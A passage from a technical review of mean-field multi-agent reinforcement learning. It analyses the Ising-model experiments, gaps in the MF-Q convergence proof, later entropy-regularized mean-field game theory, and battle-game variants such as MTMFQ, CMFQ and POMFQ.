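The value $m = 0$ always solves this equation. The right-hand side has slope $2\lambda/T$ at zero. When $T > 2\lambda$, this slope is below 1, so the curve stays closer to zero than the line $y = m$ does, and $m = 0$ is the only solution. When $T < 2\lambda$, the curve starts out steeper than the line and then flattens, so it also crosses the line once on each side of zero, which gives three solutions in total.

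| Temperature ($\lambda = 1$) | Slope at zero | Solutions of the mean-field equation | Exact magnetization of an infinite grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.22 | 0, ±0.97 | ±0.96 |
| 1.2 | 1.67 | 0, ±0.91 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 0, ±0.71 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The mean-field equation is almost right at a temperature of 0.9, but at 1.2 it predicts strong magnetization where an infinite grid has none. Its critical temperature of 2 is 76% too high.

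MF-Q avoids this error because its agents respond to the actual mean of their own four neighbours, which varies across the grid. The local mean is high inside a patch of up spins even if the whole grid is balanced, and the equation leaves out these differences. Despite the method's name, the experiment is therefore no evidence that a mean-field approximation in the physicist's sense is accurate. If every spin received the average of the whole grid, the agents would follow the equation and the phase change would move from a temperature of about 1.2 to about 2. The choice of neighbourhood can change the result even in a game where the local mean contains everything an agent needs.

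### When all spins move at once

Heat-bath sampling converges to the Ising equilibrium if it updates spins one at a time, but MF-Q agents act simultaneously. The review *Metastability of synchronous and asynchronous dynamics* (2022) compares the two procedures and stresses that simultaneous updates converge to a different distribution.

Cirillo and colleagues show where the difference comes from. Suppose we colour the grid like a chessboard. All neighbours of a black square are white, and vice versa, so each new spin depends only on old spins of the other colour. The black spins at even time steps and the white spins at odd time steps therefore form one history, the remaining spins form another, and neither affects the other. At low temperatures each history settles on a direction, but the two directions need not be the same. If one history settles on up and the other on down, the grid shows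 a chessboard pattern that reverses at every step, like the one that trapped the agents on the 4×4 grid.

Each history on its own correctly simulates the Ising model. It redraws all black spins given the white ones, then all white spins given the black ones, which is valid because spins of the same colour do not interact. *Snowball* (2026), a paper on hardware that solves optimization problems with Ising models, mentions such checkerboard updates as a way to reduce the oscillations that fully simultaneous updates can cause. Because both histories are correct simulations, the critical temperature is still 1.13, but the order parameter can be misleading. In a chessboard pattern, half the spins point up and half point down, so the order parameter is close to zero even though both histories are highly ordered.

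The MF-Q and simulation curves nearly coincided, so the reported runs must mostly have avoided this pattern. Learning may have helped, because agents in an alternating chessboard earn −2 at every step, which lowers the Q-values of the actions that keep the pattern going.

### Contraction and several equilibria

The mean-field equation also shows how temperature affects convergence. If all agents respond to the grid's average spin in the previous step, the average changes from $m$ to $\tanh(2\lambda m/T)$ at each step. With $\lambda = 1$ and a temperature of 4, an average of 0.8 falls to 0.38, then 0.19, then 0.09, and converges to zero, as it does from any other starting value.

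This map is a contraction, meaning it brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. Its slope is never more than $2\lambda/T$, so at a temperature of 4 each step at least halves the distance between two averages. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, because the map would leave both in place and the distance between them would not shrink. Repeating a contraction therefore leads to the same fixed point from every starting point.

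At a temperature of 1, an average that starts at 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and settles at 0.96. An average that starts at −0.1 settles at −0.96. The map is no longer a contraction, since two averages that start 0.2 apart end up 1.92 apart. The agents still settle, but the average they reach depends on which way a small initial majority leans. Both outcomes are equally good for the agents, so neither can be singled out as the solution.

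The same limit applies if each spin on the grid has its own expected value and responds to those of its four neighbours. Each neighbour contributes a slope of at most $\lambda/(2T)$, which adds up to $2\lambda/T$, so convergence to one solution is guaranteed above $T = 2\lambda$. Yang and colleagues found aligned spins at 0.9 and patches at 1.2, both below 2. In this game, the mean-field equation therefore guarantees convergence only at temperatures where the agents fail to coordinate. In the only solution above 2, every spin is equally likely to point up or down and has an expected reward of zero, although each agent could get 2 if they aligned.

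### What Theorem 1 promises

Yang and colleagues nevertheless state a general convergence result. According to their Theorem 1, the Q-values of MF-Q converge with probability one to the Nash Q-values, which are the values of actions when all agents play an equilibrium from then on. The theorem covers games with finitely many states under these conditions:

- The agents try every action in every situation infinitely often, and rewards are bounded.
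- Exploration never stops, but the policy becomes greedy in the limit. For a Boltzmann policy, this means that the temperature goes to zero.
- In every stage game that arises during training, the Nash equilibrium is either a global optimum or a saddle point.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. Rates of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ satisfy this.

At a global optimum, every agent gets at least as much as under any other joint policy. At a saddle point, no agent gains by changing its policy alone, and no agent loses if the others change theirs.

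The proof follows the error of the Q-values, $\Delta_t = Q_t - Q_*$, where $Q_*$ stands for the Nash Q-values. Each update replaces a small part of the old error with the error of the new target, which one can split in two:

$$F_t = \big[\,r_t + \gamma v^{\text{Nash}}_t(s') - Q_*\,\big] + \gamma\big[\,v^{\text{MF}}_t(s') - v^{\text{Nash}}_t(s')\,\big]$$

The first bracket is the error that Nash Q-learning would make, and Hu and Wellman had already shown that its expected size is at most $\gamma$ times the current error. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, an error of 10 gives a target off by at most 9 on average. The second bracket contains the difference between the mean-field value, which the agents expect from their Boltzmann policies, and the value of an equilibrium. If this difference goes to zero and the random variation of the targets stays limited, a standard result on noisy averages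 implies that the whole error also goes to zero.

The only new part of the proof is therefore showing that $v^{\text{MF}}$ approaches $v^{\text{Nash}}$. Yang and colleagues' Proposition 1 is meant to show that the Boltzmann policies form a contraction, so that the agents settle on a single set of policies. The condition on stage games then ensures that all equilibria of the permitted kind have the same value, so it does not matter which one the agents reach.

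For global optima, this is true by definition. For two saddle points, $\pi$ and $\rho$, suppose everyone plays $\pi$. If agent $j$ alone switches to its part of $\rho$, it cannot gain. If the others then switch to $\rho$ as well, agent $j$ again cannot gain, because it cannot lose when the others leave $\rho$. Agent $j$ therefore gets at least as much at $\pi$ as at $\rho$. Exchanging $\pi$ and $\rho$ in the argument gives the opposite inequality, so the two values are equal.

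The Ising experiment hardly tests any of this because it has no next state. Both value terms therefore disappear, and the Q-values only have to match the rewards. They can do so even if the agents never reach an equilibrium.

### How restrictive is the condition on stage games?

Some ordinary games violate it. At the intersection with two cars, each equilibrium lets one car go first. Neither equilibrium is a global optimum, because the car that waits would do better in the other one. They also aren't saddle points, because the car that goes first would do worse if the waiting car rushed too.

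The Ising game has two global optima, all up and all down, but it also has other equilibria. Suppose the 20×20 grid wraps around, and ten adjacent columns point up while the other ten point down. The 80 spins along the borders each agree with three neighbours and earn 1, while the other 320 each earn 2. A border spin that flipped would earn −1, so no agent gains by changing alone. The average reward is 1.8, and the order parameter is zero.

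At a temperature of 0.1, a border spin flips only about once in 500 million steps, so the stripes could last almost forever. At 0.9, it flips about once in ten steps and the border can move, which is a good reason to start hot and cool down slowly, as Yang and colleagues did. But if such a game had future states, the proof would use the aligned equilibria's value of 2, while real agents might be stuck at 1.8 because nothing in MF-Q directs them to the better equilibrium.

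Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is a strong constraint on every stage game encountered in training, but say that in practice it "appears not to be a necessary condition" for convergence, citing similar findings by Hu and Wellman. This reasonably describes their experiments, but Hu and Wellman's results support it only in part, because learning sometimes failed to converge in Hu and Wellman's game with several equilibrium Q-functions. An algorithm that often converges when a theorem's conditions are not met may be useful, but why it works needs a different explanation.

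### Where the proof breaks down

The more serious problems concern temperature. Proposition 1 in the main text requires a "sufficiently low temperature β". Its proof in the appendix ends with the opposite condition,

$$T > \frac{K}{2},$$

and the comment that the temperature has to be sufficiently large. Here $K$ limits how much the Q-function can change when the agent's action changes. The contradiction may be one of wording only, because the proof treats β as $1/T$, so a low β would be a high temperature.

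The proof still conflicts with the theorem's own conditions. The policy has to become greedy, which sends $T$ to zero, but the contraction requires $T$ to stay above $K/2$. $K$ depends on the game's rewards, so it does not shrink with the temperature. In any game where an agent's action makes a lasting difference to its reward, the temperature must eventually fall below $K/2$. The proof then has no contraction at the stage when it needs the mean-field value to approach the equilibrium value.

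The condition $T > K/2$ also comes from the wrong comparison. The proof compares two actions of an agent while holding the mean action fixed, so it does not measure the feedback between agents. To capture that feedback as agents repeatedly respond to one another, it would need to measure how much an agent's policy changes when the mean action changes.

The two comparisons happen to agree in the Ising game because the reward is the product of the spin and the mean. Flipping a spin changes its Q-value by at most $4\lambda$, so the condition becomes $T > 2\lambda$, which is the correct threshold.

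An example with many cars on a road shows that they can differ. Suppose rushing is worth 1 more than yielding when fewer than 49% of the other cars rush and 1 less when more than 51% do, with a linear change in between. A car's own action never changes the value by more than 1, so $K = 1$ and any temperature above 0.5 should be enough. But at a temperature of 1, if 40% of the cars rush, 73% rush in the next step. Yielding is then worth more, so the share falls to 27%, and it keeps alternating between 73% and 27% forever. A contraction would require a temperature above 25, at which the cars would choose almost at random.

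The condition can also be much stricter than necessary. If rushing is always worth 10 more than yielding, whatever the other cars do, then $K = 10$ and the condition requires a temperature above 5. But the policies in this case do not depend on the mean action, so they settle at any temperature.

The cooling schedule also fails to satisfy the theorem, which requires agents to try every action infinitely often while their policy becomes greedy. To keep trying an action that is worse by $\Delta$, an agent must lower its temperature no faster than about $\Delta/\log t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, the probability of trying the action is about $1/t$, and these probabilities add up to infinity. In the Ising experiment, Yang and colleagues repeatedly multiplied the exploration temperature by a constant factor below one. If it kept falling this way, exploration would soon cease for good. If it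 stopped at the temperature of the simulated magnet, as the comparison with the Metropolis method requires, the policy would never become greedy.

The published argument does not establish that MF-Q converges, although the Q-values may well converge in many games. The appendix contains a weaker but better supported claim that if all other agents stop changing their policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can learn a best response to them. This doesn't help predict what happens while all the agents are learning.

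### What later theory guarantees

Later researchers studied the role of temperature mainly in mean-field games, where the population is infinite and an agent responds to the distribution of the others' states. A standard method for these games calculates a deterministic best response to the current population, lets the whole population adopt it, and repeats. In *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cui and Koeppl (2021) proved that for games with finitely many states, actions and time steps, this procedure is a contraction only if the population ends up the same whatever it responds to.

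The reason is that best responses can change abruptly. In the Ising game at zero temperature, an average spin of 0.01 makes all spins point up, and an average of −0.01 makes them all point down. A difference of 0.02 between the averages therefore grows to 2, the largest possible, whereas a contraction would shrink it.

The procedure may still converge, as it does for the spins. It fails to converge in an example by Cui and Koeppl, in which agents go left or right and receive a penalty proportional to the share that made the same choice. If 60% go left, everyone's best response is to go right, and then everyone's best response is to go left. The only equilibrium is an even split, and the population never reaches it. At low temperatures, therefore, agents that gain by agreeing may have several equilibria, while agents that gain by avoiding one another may keep switching without reaching one.

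A Boltzmann policy smooths out the jump. Cui and Koeppl proved that the procedure becomes a contraction if the temperature is high enough. With two actions and no initial preference for either, a temperature above $K_Q K_\Psi$ is enough. $K_Q$ bounds how strongly the Q-values react to a change in the population, and $K_\Psi$ bounds how strongly the population reacts to a change in policy. Together, these two reactions form the feedback that the 2018 proof left out. In the left-right game, both constants are 1, so the theorem guarantees convergence above a temperature of 1. In the experiments, the procedure converged at temperatures from 0.7 upward.

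They also proved that, as the temperature goes to zero, the fixed-point policies become approximate Nash equilibria of a large but finite game. A high temperature makes the procedure converge but can leave the policies far from equilibrium. Whether any temperature gives both convergence and a good policy depends on the game. In an epidemic model, convergence slowed as the temperature fell, until the population began to cycle. In a taxi game, they found no temperature at which the algorithm both converged and performed well. Most situations in that game require one specific action, so a highly random policy does very badly.

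A high temperature normally pulls the agents towards choosing uniformly among all actions. As one remedy, Cui and Koeppl ran the procedure for a while, replaced this uniform reference with the resulting policy, and started again. In the epidemic model, exploitability, which is how much a single agent could gain by deviating, fell to 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best fixed temperature with a uniform reference. They did not try the method with deep reinforcement learning because it has to solve the whole learning problem repeatedly.

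Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, extended such guarantees to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. These agents also receive a bonus for randomness, in proportion to the temperature $\delta$. The procedure is a contraction if

$$K_1 < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \delta > \frac{K_1 L_1(\varepsilon+K_1)}{\varepsilon^2(\varepsilon-K_1)}.$$

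The constants $K_1$ and $L_1$ limit how strongly the transition probabilities and the rewards react to changes in the state, the action and the population. $\varepsilon$ is the part of the next state's probability that stays the same whatever the agents do. The first inequality does not contain the temperature, so if the transitions react too strongly to the population, this theorem gives no guarantee however much randomness one adds. If they react only weakly, a low temperature is enough, and the solution stays close to an equilibrium of the game without the bonus.

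Akbaş and colleagues give an example in which users of a network choose between two routes. The formula requires a temperature above 0.793, and they set it to 2, where each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by at least 29%. The users then chose almost at random, taking the more reliable route with a probability of 0.47 or 0.48, depending on the state of their connection. This is optimal when the objective includes a bonus for randomness.

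Their review of earlier work suggests that this drawback is hard to avoid. They cite a result by Yardim and colleagues that, without special structure such as a contraction, computing even an approximate equilibrium of a mean-field game is PPAD-complete. Finding the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, the step that made Nash Q-learning impractical, is in the same class of hard problems.

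## Battle games: agents that differ, move and die

The last test in the 2018 paper was a simulated battle, in which soldiers move around, fight for different sides and die. In the Ising model, by contrast, a spin always has the same four neighbours, and all four matter equally. Several later groups used the same battle simulator to test better kinds of average.

### Two armies of 64

The simulator, MAgent, runs games with many agents on a grid. In its battle game, two armies of 64 identical soldiers face each other, and each soldier can move to a nearby cell or attack one. Yang and colleagues used the default rewards:

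| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Killing an enemy | 5 |
| Attacking an enemy | 0.2 |
| Moving | −0.005 |
| Attacking an empty cell | −0.1 |
| Being attacked or killed | −0.1 |

These rewards favour aggression. A kill earns 50 times what a death costs, although a dead soldier also earns nothing more.

Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q with independent Q-learning, and MF-AC with an actor-critic that had no mean action. The settings within each pair were almost the same, so a difference in results should come mostly from the averaging. They left out MADDPG because its central critic needs a fixed number of agents, and soldiers die during a battle. A mean action has the same length however many soldiers survive.

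Each algorithm trained for 2,000 rounds of self-play, controlling both armies. The trained armies then met in 2,000 test battles. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat the ordinary actor-critic. The paper shows the win rates in a bar chart without giving the numbers, but it reports the same ranking in games with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

Independent Q-learning also did far better than MF-AC, even though only MF-AC's critic takes the other soldiers' actions into account. So in this game, the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered more than adding a mean action to the actor-critic. Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Q-learning trains from a replay buffer, which may make learning steadier. It also tends to overestimate values because it uses the maximum estimated value, and they think this could help an agent find good responses while the others are still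 changing. They did not test either explanation separately. From the published experiments, He and colleagues also conclude that MF-AC rarely improves on MF-Q.

With 2,000 battles, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.1 percentage points. That is precise for two particular trained armies, but it does not measure how much the win rate would vary if both algorithms were trained again from the start. Some later studies repeated the training 20 or 50 times to address this.

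### What a plain average hides

If a soldier sees five agents attacking and five retreating, their mean action is the same whether its comrades are chasing the enemy or the enemy is chasing its comrades. The soldier should probably join the chase in the first case and run in the second.

Deligentfool's program avoids this confusion by giving each soldier only the average action of its own army, but that average gives a soldier at the far end of the map the same weight as one in the next cell.

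An average also doesn't show how attacks are distributed. In the battles of Subramanian and colleagues, a soldier has 10 health points, loses 2 with every hit and regains 0.1 per step. A lone attacker needs six hits in a row to kill a healthy soldier, while five attackers together can do it in one step. Yet the mean action is the same whether five attackers target one soldier or five different ones.

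The Q-network can still receive some of this information through the state, which includes the soldier's own view of the battlefield. A better average helps only to the extent that it adds information to this view or makes the view easier to use.

### One average for each type

The most direct way to separate friends from enemies is to average them separately. Subramanian and colleagues divide an agent's neighbours into $M$ types and give the Q-function one mean action for each:

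$$Q^j(s, a^j, \bar{a}^j_1, \bar{a}^j_2, \dots, \bar{a}^j_M)$$

The rest of MF-Q stays the same. The paper illustrates the benefit with an agent that spins up or down and has two pairs of neighbours. The agent earns 2 for matching the first pair and loses 2 for matching the second. In two stages out of three, the first pair spins up and the second down, so the agent should spin up. In every third stage, the pairs swap directions, so it should spin down.

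Two of the four neighbours spin up at every stage, so the average action is the same in every situation and MF-Q cannot distinguish them. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value for spinning up is 0.38 after two stages. The third stage lowers this to 0.142, which is still above the value for spinning down, so the agent keeps spinning up. In the long run it earns $(2+2-2)/3 \approx 0.67$ per stage. An agent with a separate average for each pair can earn 2 at every stage.

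The derivation follows the one for a single average. Subramanian and colleagues assume that the neighbours can be divided into $X$ groups, each with one agent of every type, and that the Q-function is an average of one term per group. If the types have different numbers of agents, placeholder agents fill the gaps. A term can now include a joint effect between types, such as the advantage of attacking an enemy that a teammate is also attacking.

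This makes the factorization more flexible, but the averaging step is no longer exact for discrete actions. Suppose there are two groups, each with one comrade and one enemy, and a term that is 1 if both attack and 0 otherwise. If both members of one group attack and neither member of the other does, the average of the terms is 0.5. If only the comrade attacks in one group and only the enemy attacks in the other, the average is 0. Half of the comrades and half of the enemies attack in both cases, so no function of the two mean actions can give both averages.

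### A bound that is missing a square

Subramanian and colleagues also bound the error, first showing that averaging each type separately brings the actions closer to their averages. If eight comrades all attack and eight enemies all retreat, each action is a distance of 0.71 from the common average but equals the average of its own type.

They then state that the error is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L\,\varepsilon,$$

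where $L$ limits the curvature of the Q-function and $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the average length of the deviations $\delta$. The proof starts from the Taylor remainder of the 2018 paper, which is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and repeats that paper's slip of writing $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. With the square restored, the bound is

$$\frac{L}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{X}\sum_{i=1}^{X}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2.$$

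The slip is harmless when every deviation is shorter than 1, because squaring such a length makes it smaller. With several types, however, $\delta$ combines the deviations of one agent of each type and is often longer than 1. With two types and four equally common actions, every $\delta$ has a squared length of 1.5 and a length of 1.22. For the function $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert a\rVert^2$, the error is then $0.75L$, which exceeds the printed bound of $0.61L$.

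Multiplying the printed bound by $\sqrt{2M}$ makes it valid, because a deviation is never longer than $\sqrt{2M}$. For two types, this doubles the bound. The paper's convergence theorem has a larger problem, because it relies on the 2018 paper's contraction argument and so has the same gaps.

### Four teams, food and predators

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method, MTMFQ, in three MAgent games against MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. They trained each algorithm for 2,000 games and repeated every experiment 50 times.

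In the first game, four teams of 72 soldiers fought for at most 500 steps, and the team with the most survivors won. Each algorithm controlled one team. MTMFQ won 60% of 1,000 games, compared with the 25% or so expected if all four teams were equally good.

The team assignments may have helped MTMFQ. Each team earned 100 points for killing a member of one favoured rival team and 80 or 90 for killing anyone else. MTMFQ's favoured rival was MF-AC, which had been the weakest learner in training. The algorithms kept the same teams throughout, so the 60% may partly reflect a weak opponent.

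The second game added food, worth 80 points per item. MTMFQ again won the most games, and its training levelled off after about 1,500 games, compared with 1,800 for the other algorithms.

The third game had two teams of predators and two of prey, and the agents had no information about who belonged to which type. At every step, MTMFQ used K-means clustering to sort agents into groups with similar recent actions. Predators attack more and prey move more, so the groups were fairly easy to find once the agents had learned to behave differently. For the first 600 games of training, MTMFQ was no better than the other algorithms and sometimes worse. This time the researchers rotated the algorithms among the teams. MTMFQ still won the most games, but fewer than before.

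Computing the averages takes almost no extra computation, since each agent is counted in only one of them. The Q-network's input for the others' actions becomes $M$ times as long, and if the types are unknown, the agents must also be clustered. Subramanian and colleagues write that extra computation is the only drawback of using more types and that there is no risk of overfitting.

That seems too optimistic. If 288 agents have two actions each, a single average can take 289 values. Four averages over 72 agents each can take $73^4$, or about 28 million, combinations, and the network has to learn what these mean from the same number of battles. With one type per agent, the network again receives the full list of actions, from which the central critic in the road-sharing task failed to learn. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) instead dropped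 the assumption that all agents learn the same policy, so that every agent in a population may differ.

### Weighting the neighbours

Even within one army, some soldiers matter more than others. A weighted average can reflect this by giving each neighbour $k$ its own weight $w^k$:

$$\check{a}^j = \sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}(j)} w^k a^k, \qquad \sum_k w^k = 1$$

When all the weights are equal, the weighted mean action is the ordinary mean action. The first-order terms of the Taylor expansion still cancel when the weights differ, because the weighted deviations from the weighted mean also sum to zero.

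One way to choose the weights is attention. A small network gives each neighbour a score $e^k$ based on the features of both agents, and the weights are

$$w^k = \frac{\exp(e^k)}{\sum_l \exp(e^l)}.$$

Such a network can learn to give a nearby attacker more weight than a distant one. Ma and colleagues object that the version they tested needs the neighbours' observations, which a real agent may not have. They also argue that the scores measure similarity, so an agent may give its closest neighbours high weights only because they see almost the same things it does.

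Their own method, causal mean-field Q-learning (CMFQ), asks how much the agent's policy would change if one neighbour's action replaced the average. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart:

$$E^k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^j(\cdot\mid s,\bar{a}^j)\,\big\|\,\pi^j(\cdot\mid s,a^k)\big), \qquad w^k = \frac{E^k+\varepsilon}{\sum_l (E^l+\varepsilon)}$$

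Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number that evens out the weights. If it is very large, all weights become equal and the method becomes MF-Q.

For example, a soldier might have four neighbours, one attacking and three retreating. Given the plain average of their actions, it attacks with probability 0.6. This probability would fall to 0.1 if all four attacked and rise to 0.7 if all four retreated. The effect $E$ is then 0.75 for the attacking neighbour and 0.02 for each of the others. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the attacking neighbour gets a weight of 0.91 instead of 0.25, so the soldier responds almost as if all four were attacking.

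$E^k$ depends on the neighbour's action but, despite the formula's name, not on who the neighbour is or where it stands. Two neighbours that take the same action always get the same weight, even if one is in the next cell and the other is at the edge of view. CMFQ therefore gives more weight to certain actions, not to certain agents, so it would not solve the earlier problem of the truck among the cars.

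It also means that one can calculate the weighted average from the state and the plain average alone:

$$\check{a}^j_i = \frac{\bar{a}^j_i\,(E_i+\varepsilon)}{\sum_l \bar{a}^j_l\,(E_l+\varepsilon)},$$

where $E_i$ is the effect of action $i$. The Q-network gets no new information about the neighbours. If CMFQ performs better, the reason must be that its average is easier to learn from or works better in unfamiliar situations.

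The same property could reduce the method's computation. In their pseudocode, Ma and colleagues calculate a separate effect for every neighbour, and each one takes an extra evaluation of the policy. An agent with 63 neighbours would need 63 extra evaluations per step. Calculating one effect per action gives the same result, so an agent with ten actions would need at most ten. This would not work for attention, because its scores differ between neighbours that take the same action.

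### More soldiers than in training

Ma and colleagues trained CMFQ, MF-Q, an attention-based version of MF-Q and independent Q-learning in battles of 64 against 64. Their rewards make cooperation harder than in the 2018 game. A soldier loses 0.1 points for each attack, and only the soldier that lands the fatal blow gets the 5 points for a kill, so each has an incentive to let others strike first.

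At the size used in training, CMFQ did best, followed by attention, MF-Q and independent Q-learning. A version of CMFQ with random effects did worse than MF-Q, so unequal weights alone do not help. CMFQ kept its lead for values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 1, although its win rate moved closer to MF-Q's at large values. Ma and colleagues also observed that soldiers trained with CMFQ surrounded their enemies and helped a comrade that attacked, while those trained with MF-Q tended to attack head-on.

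In the more unusual test, algorithms trained with 64 soldiers per side controlled armies of 100 and 400 without further training. Their opponents were MF-Q armies trained at the new size. Of the algorithms trained with 64 soldiers, MF-Q did worst and attention did slightly better. CMFQ won nearly all its battles at 100 per side and 32% at 400 per side.

MF-Q got this poor result even though its network accepts the mean action of any number of soldiers. In a larger army, soldiers meet different crowds and combinations of actions from those in training, and the network has not necessarily learned how to respond to them. Ma and colleagues conclude that averaging solves the problem of the growing joint action space but leaves most of the non-stationarity, and that MF-Q must be retrained when the number of agents increases.

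Dilution may also be part of the problem. If one of four neighbours attacks, the attack share in the plain average is 0.25, but if one attacks while 23 others retreat, the share is only 0.04. In the example above, CMFQ would keep the weighted share above 0.9 if the policy changes smoothly with the average. This could help explain why CMFQ copes better with crowds, but it could also make soldiers overreact to a single attacker.

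The 32% also shows that the improvement is limited, since plain MF-Q soldiers trained at 400 per side still won most of the battles at that size. Where retraining is practical, it seems to help more than better weights.

A second test used predators that earn points by surrounding faster prey. After training with 20 predators and 40 prey, the algorithms controlled up to 180 predators and 360 prey. At each size, predators trained with CMFQ earned more than those trained with the other two mean-field methods, and their reward changed less as the number of agents grew. They drove prey to the edges of the map and used teammates that had already made a catch as obstacles.

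### When most of the army is out of sight

In the methods described so far, each soldier knows the actions it needs to average. In *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2020) studied soldiers that see only a few others. In one version, a soldier sees every agent within 6 units and none beyond. In the other, the chance of seeing an agent at distance $d$ is $e^{-d}$, which is 37% at distance 1 and 5% at distance 3. In the battles with 50 soldiers, an average of six to eight were visible at a time.

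The obvious estimate is the average of the visible soldiers, but it swings widely when there are only a few and does not exist when there are none. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues instead use a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible mean action. It starts with a number $\eta_i$ for each action $i$, which works like a count of imaginary earlier observations. If the soldier then sees $c_i$ others take action $i$, its expected share is

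$$\frac{\eta_i + c_i}{\sum_l (\eta_l + c_l)}.$$

With two actions and $\eta = 1$ for each, a soldier that sees five others attack and one retreat expects an attack share of $6/8 = 0.75$, whereas the plain average is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. If it sees nobody, it expects 0.5.

The soldier draws several mean actions from the distribution and averages them, rather than using this expected share directly. In the example, a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the average varies less as the number of draws increases. The researchers want some of this noise because it makes soldiers explore and may keep them from settling on a poor policy.

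When visibility depends on distance, the Q-network also receives a number $\lambda$, estimated from the distances of the visible agents. The soldier can use $\lambda$ to partly gauge how uncertain its view of the battle is when choosing between a risky attack and a cautious move.

The researchers tested both versions of the method, POMFQ, in a battle of 25 against 25, a battle with food and a predator–prey game, with 20 runs each. In the test battles, POMFQ won more than half its games against each of MF-Q, MF-AC and independent Q-learning. These results were statistically significant, but its lead in the predator–prey game during training was not. The version with $\lambda$ also beat the one without it when visibility depended on distance. POMFQ also beat recurrent networks, which can remember earlier observations, although these networks learned to gather very well in the food game.

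In some of the tests, MF-Q and MF-AC lost to independent Q-learning, so using a mean action calculated from a few visible soldiers can be worse than using no mean action.

### What the theory covers

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues write that they prove POMFQ's Q-values stay very close to those of a Nash equilibrium. Their proof does not support this. It first uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of $n$ random draws is likely to be from its expected value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each component of the estimated mean action is off by at most

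$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The paper gives the probability as $\delta$ instead of $1-\delta$. It then drops the square root when converting the deviation into an error in the Q-function, but the root should stay because the error is at most proportional to the deviation. With 100 draws and $\delta = 0.05$, the correct deviation is 0.136 and the squared one is 0.018, so the printed bound is more than seven times too small. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, whereas the printed bound implies twice as many.

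These slips would be easy to correct, but two other problems are more serious. The final bound on the Q-values is $2(Z + K\sqrt{2})$, where $Z$ is the error from the random draws and $K\sqrt{2}$ is the most an agent's Q-value can change when the agent changes its own action. More draws reduce $Z$ but not $K\sqrt{2}$. Even with infinitely many draws, the bound allows an error twice as large as the greatest possible difference in Q-value between the agent's best and worst actions, which is too large to count as close to an equilibrium in any useful sense.

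The proof also assumes that every agent is visible. The $n$ in the formula is the number of draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not the number of soldiers in view, so the theorem covers the noise that POMFQ adds on purpose but not the error from failing to see most of the army. That error can be large and one-sided because visible soldiers are mostly nearby and so are not a random sample of the army. If everyone near the front attacks and everyone at the back waits, a soldier at the front will overestimate the share attacking. The overestimate may be harmless if only nearby soldiers matter to that soldier, but then the quantity to estimate should be the local average instead of the average over the whole army.

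In *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention*, Yang, Liu and Zhou (2023) criticize POMFQ for treating visible neighbours as independent and ignoring their features. In their example, the Dirichlet distribution gives a probability of 0.31 to up, 0.42 to down, 0.14 to left and 0.13 to right. Most comrades move down, but the soldier should move up to help surround the enemy.

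The example doesn't fully support their objection. In POMFQ, these numbers estimate what the neighbours do, and the agent then uses its Q-network to choose a response, so it can learn to go up when most others go down. A fairer objection is that the estimate doesn't show which comrades are in a position to complete the circle. Their method, GAMFQ, addresses this by using attention to select the visible neighbours that matter and averaging only those. They report that it beat POMFQ and two other baselines on three MAgent tasks.

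POMFQ needs little extra computation. Each soldier counts the visible actions and makes a few random draws, and the Q-network has at most one more input. GAMFQ has to run an attention network over the visible neighbours at every step, but only six to eight are in view.

### Which baselines are missing

These methods are difficult to compare because the studies use different rewards, army sizes and visibility rules, and mostly test a new method against MF-Q and independent Q-learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues see this as a general problem in the field, citing inconsistent baselines and large differences between implementations. They point to BenchMARL, a tool that runs different algorithms on the same task, as a step towards better practice.

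The most important missing opponent is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how much the policy can change in each update. PPO can train soldiers independently or with a shared critic, but Yang and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues included neither form in their battle experiments.

Independent Q-learning beat MF-AC in the 2018 results, which suggests that changing the learning rule can matter more than adding a mean action. A stronger rule without any average might therefore also match the methods that use improved averages. Testing PPO with and without a mean action, using the same number of training battles, would separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the mean action.

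## An organization of 27 to 100 agents: when neighbourhoods hide what matters

In a battle, the soldiers that matter to an agent are mostly nearby, but a worker in a company may depend just as much on colleagues it never meets, because their choices help decide how well the company does. He et al. used a company task of this kind to compare mean actions with exact action counts. The mean-field learners' performance depended heavily on which colleagues counted as neighbours.

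### Self, group or balance

*Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* (He, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) introduced the task as Organization. At every step, each worker chooses one of three actions. The self action gives the worker a high personal reward, the group action benefits the company but is worse for the worker, and the balance action benefits both a little.

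The company's financial health has five levels. It rises by one level if more workers choose group than self, or by two if everyone chooses group. It falls by one if more choose self, and stays the same if the numbers are equal. At the lowest level, every worker receives a penalty.

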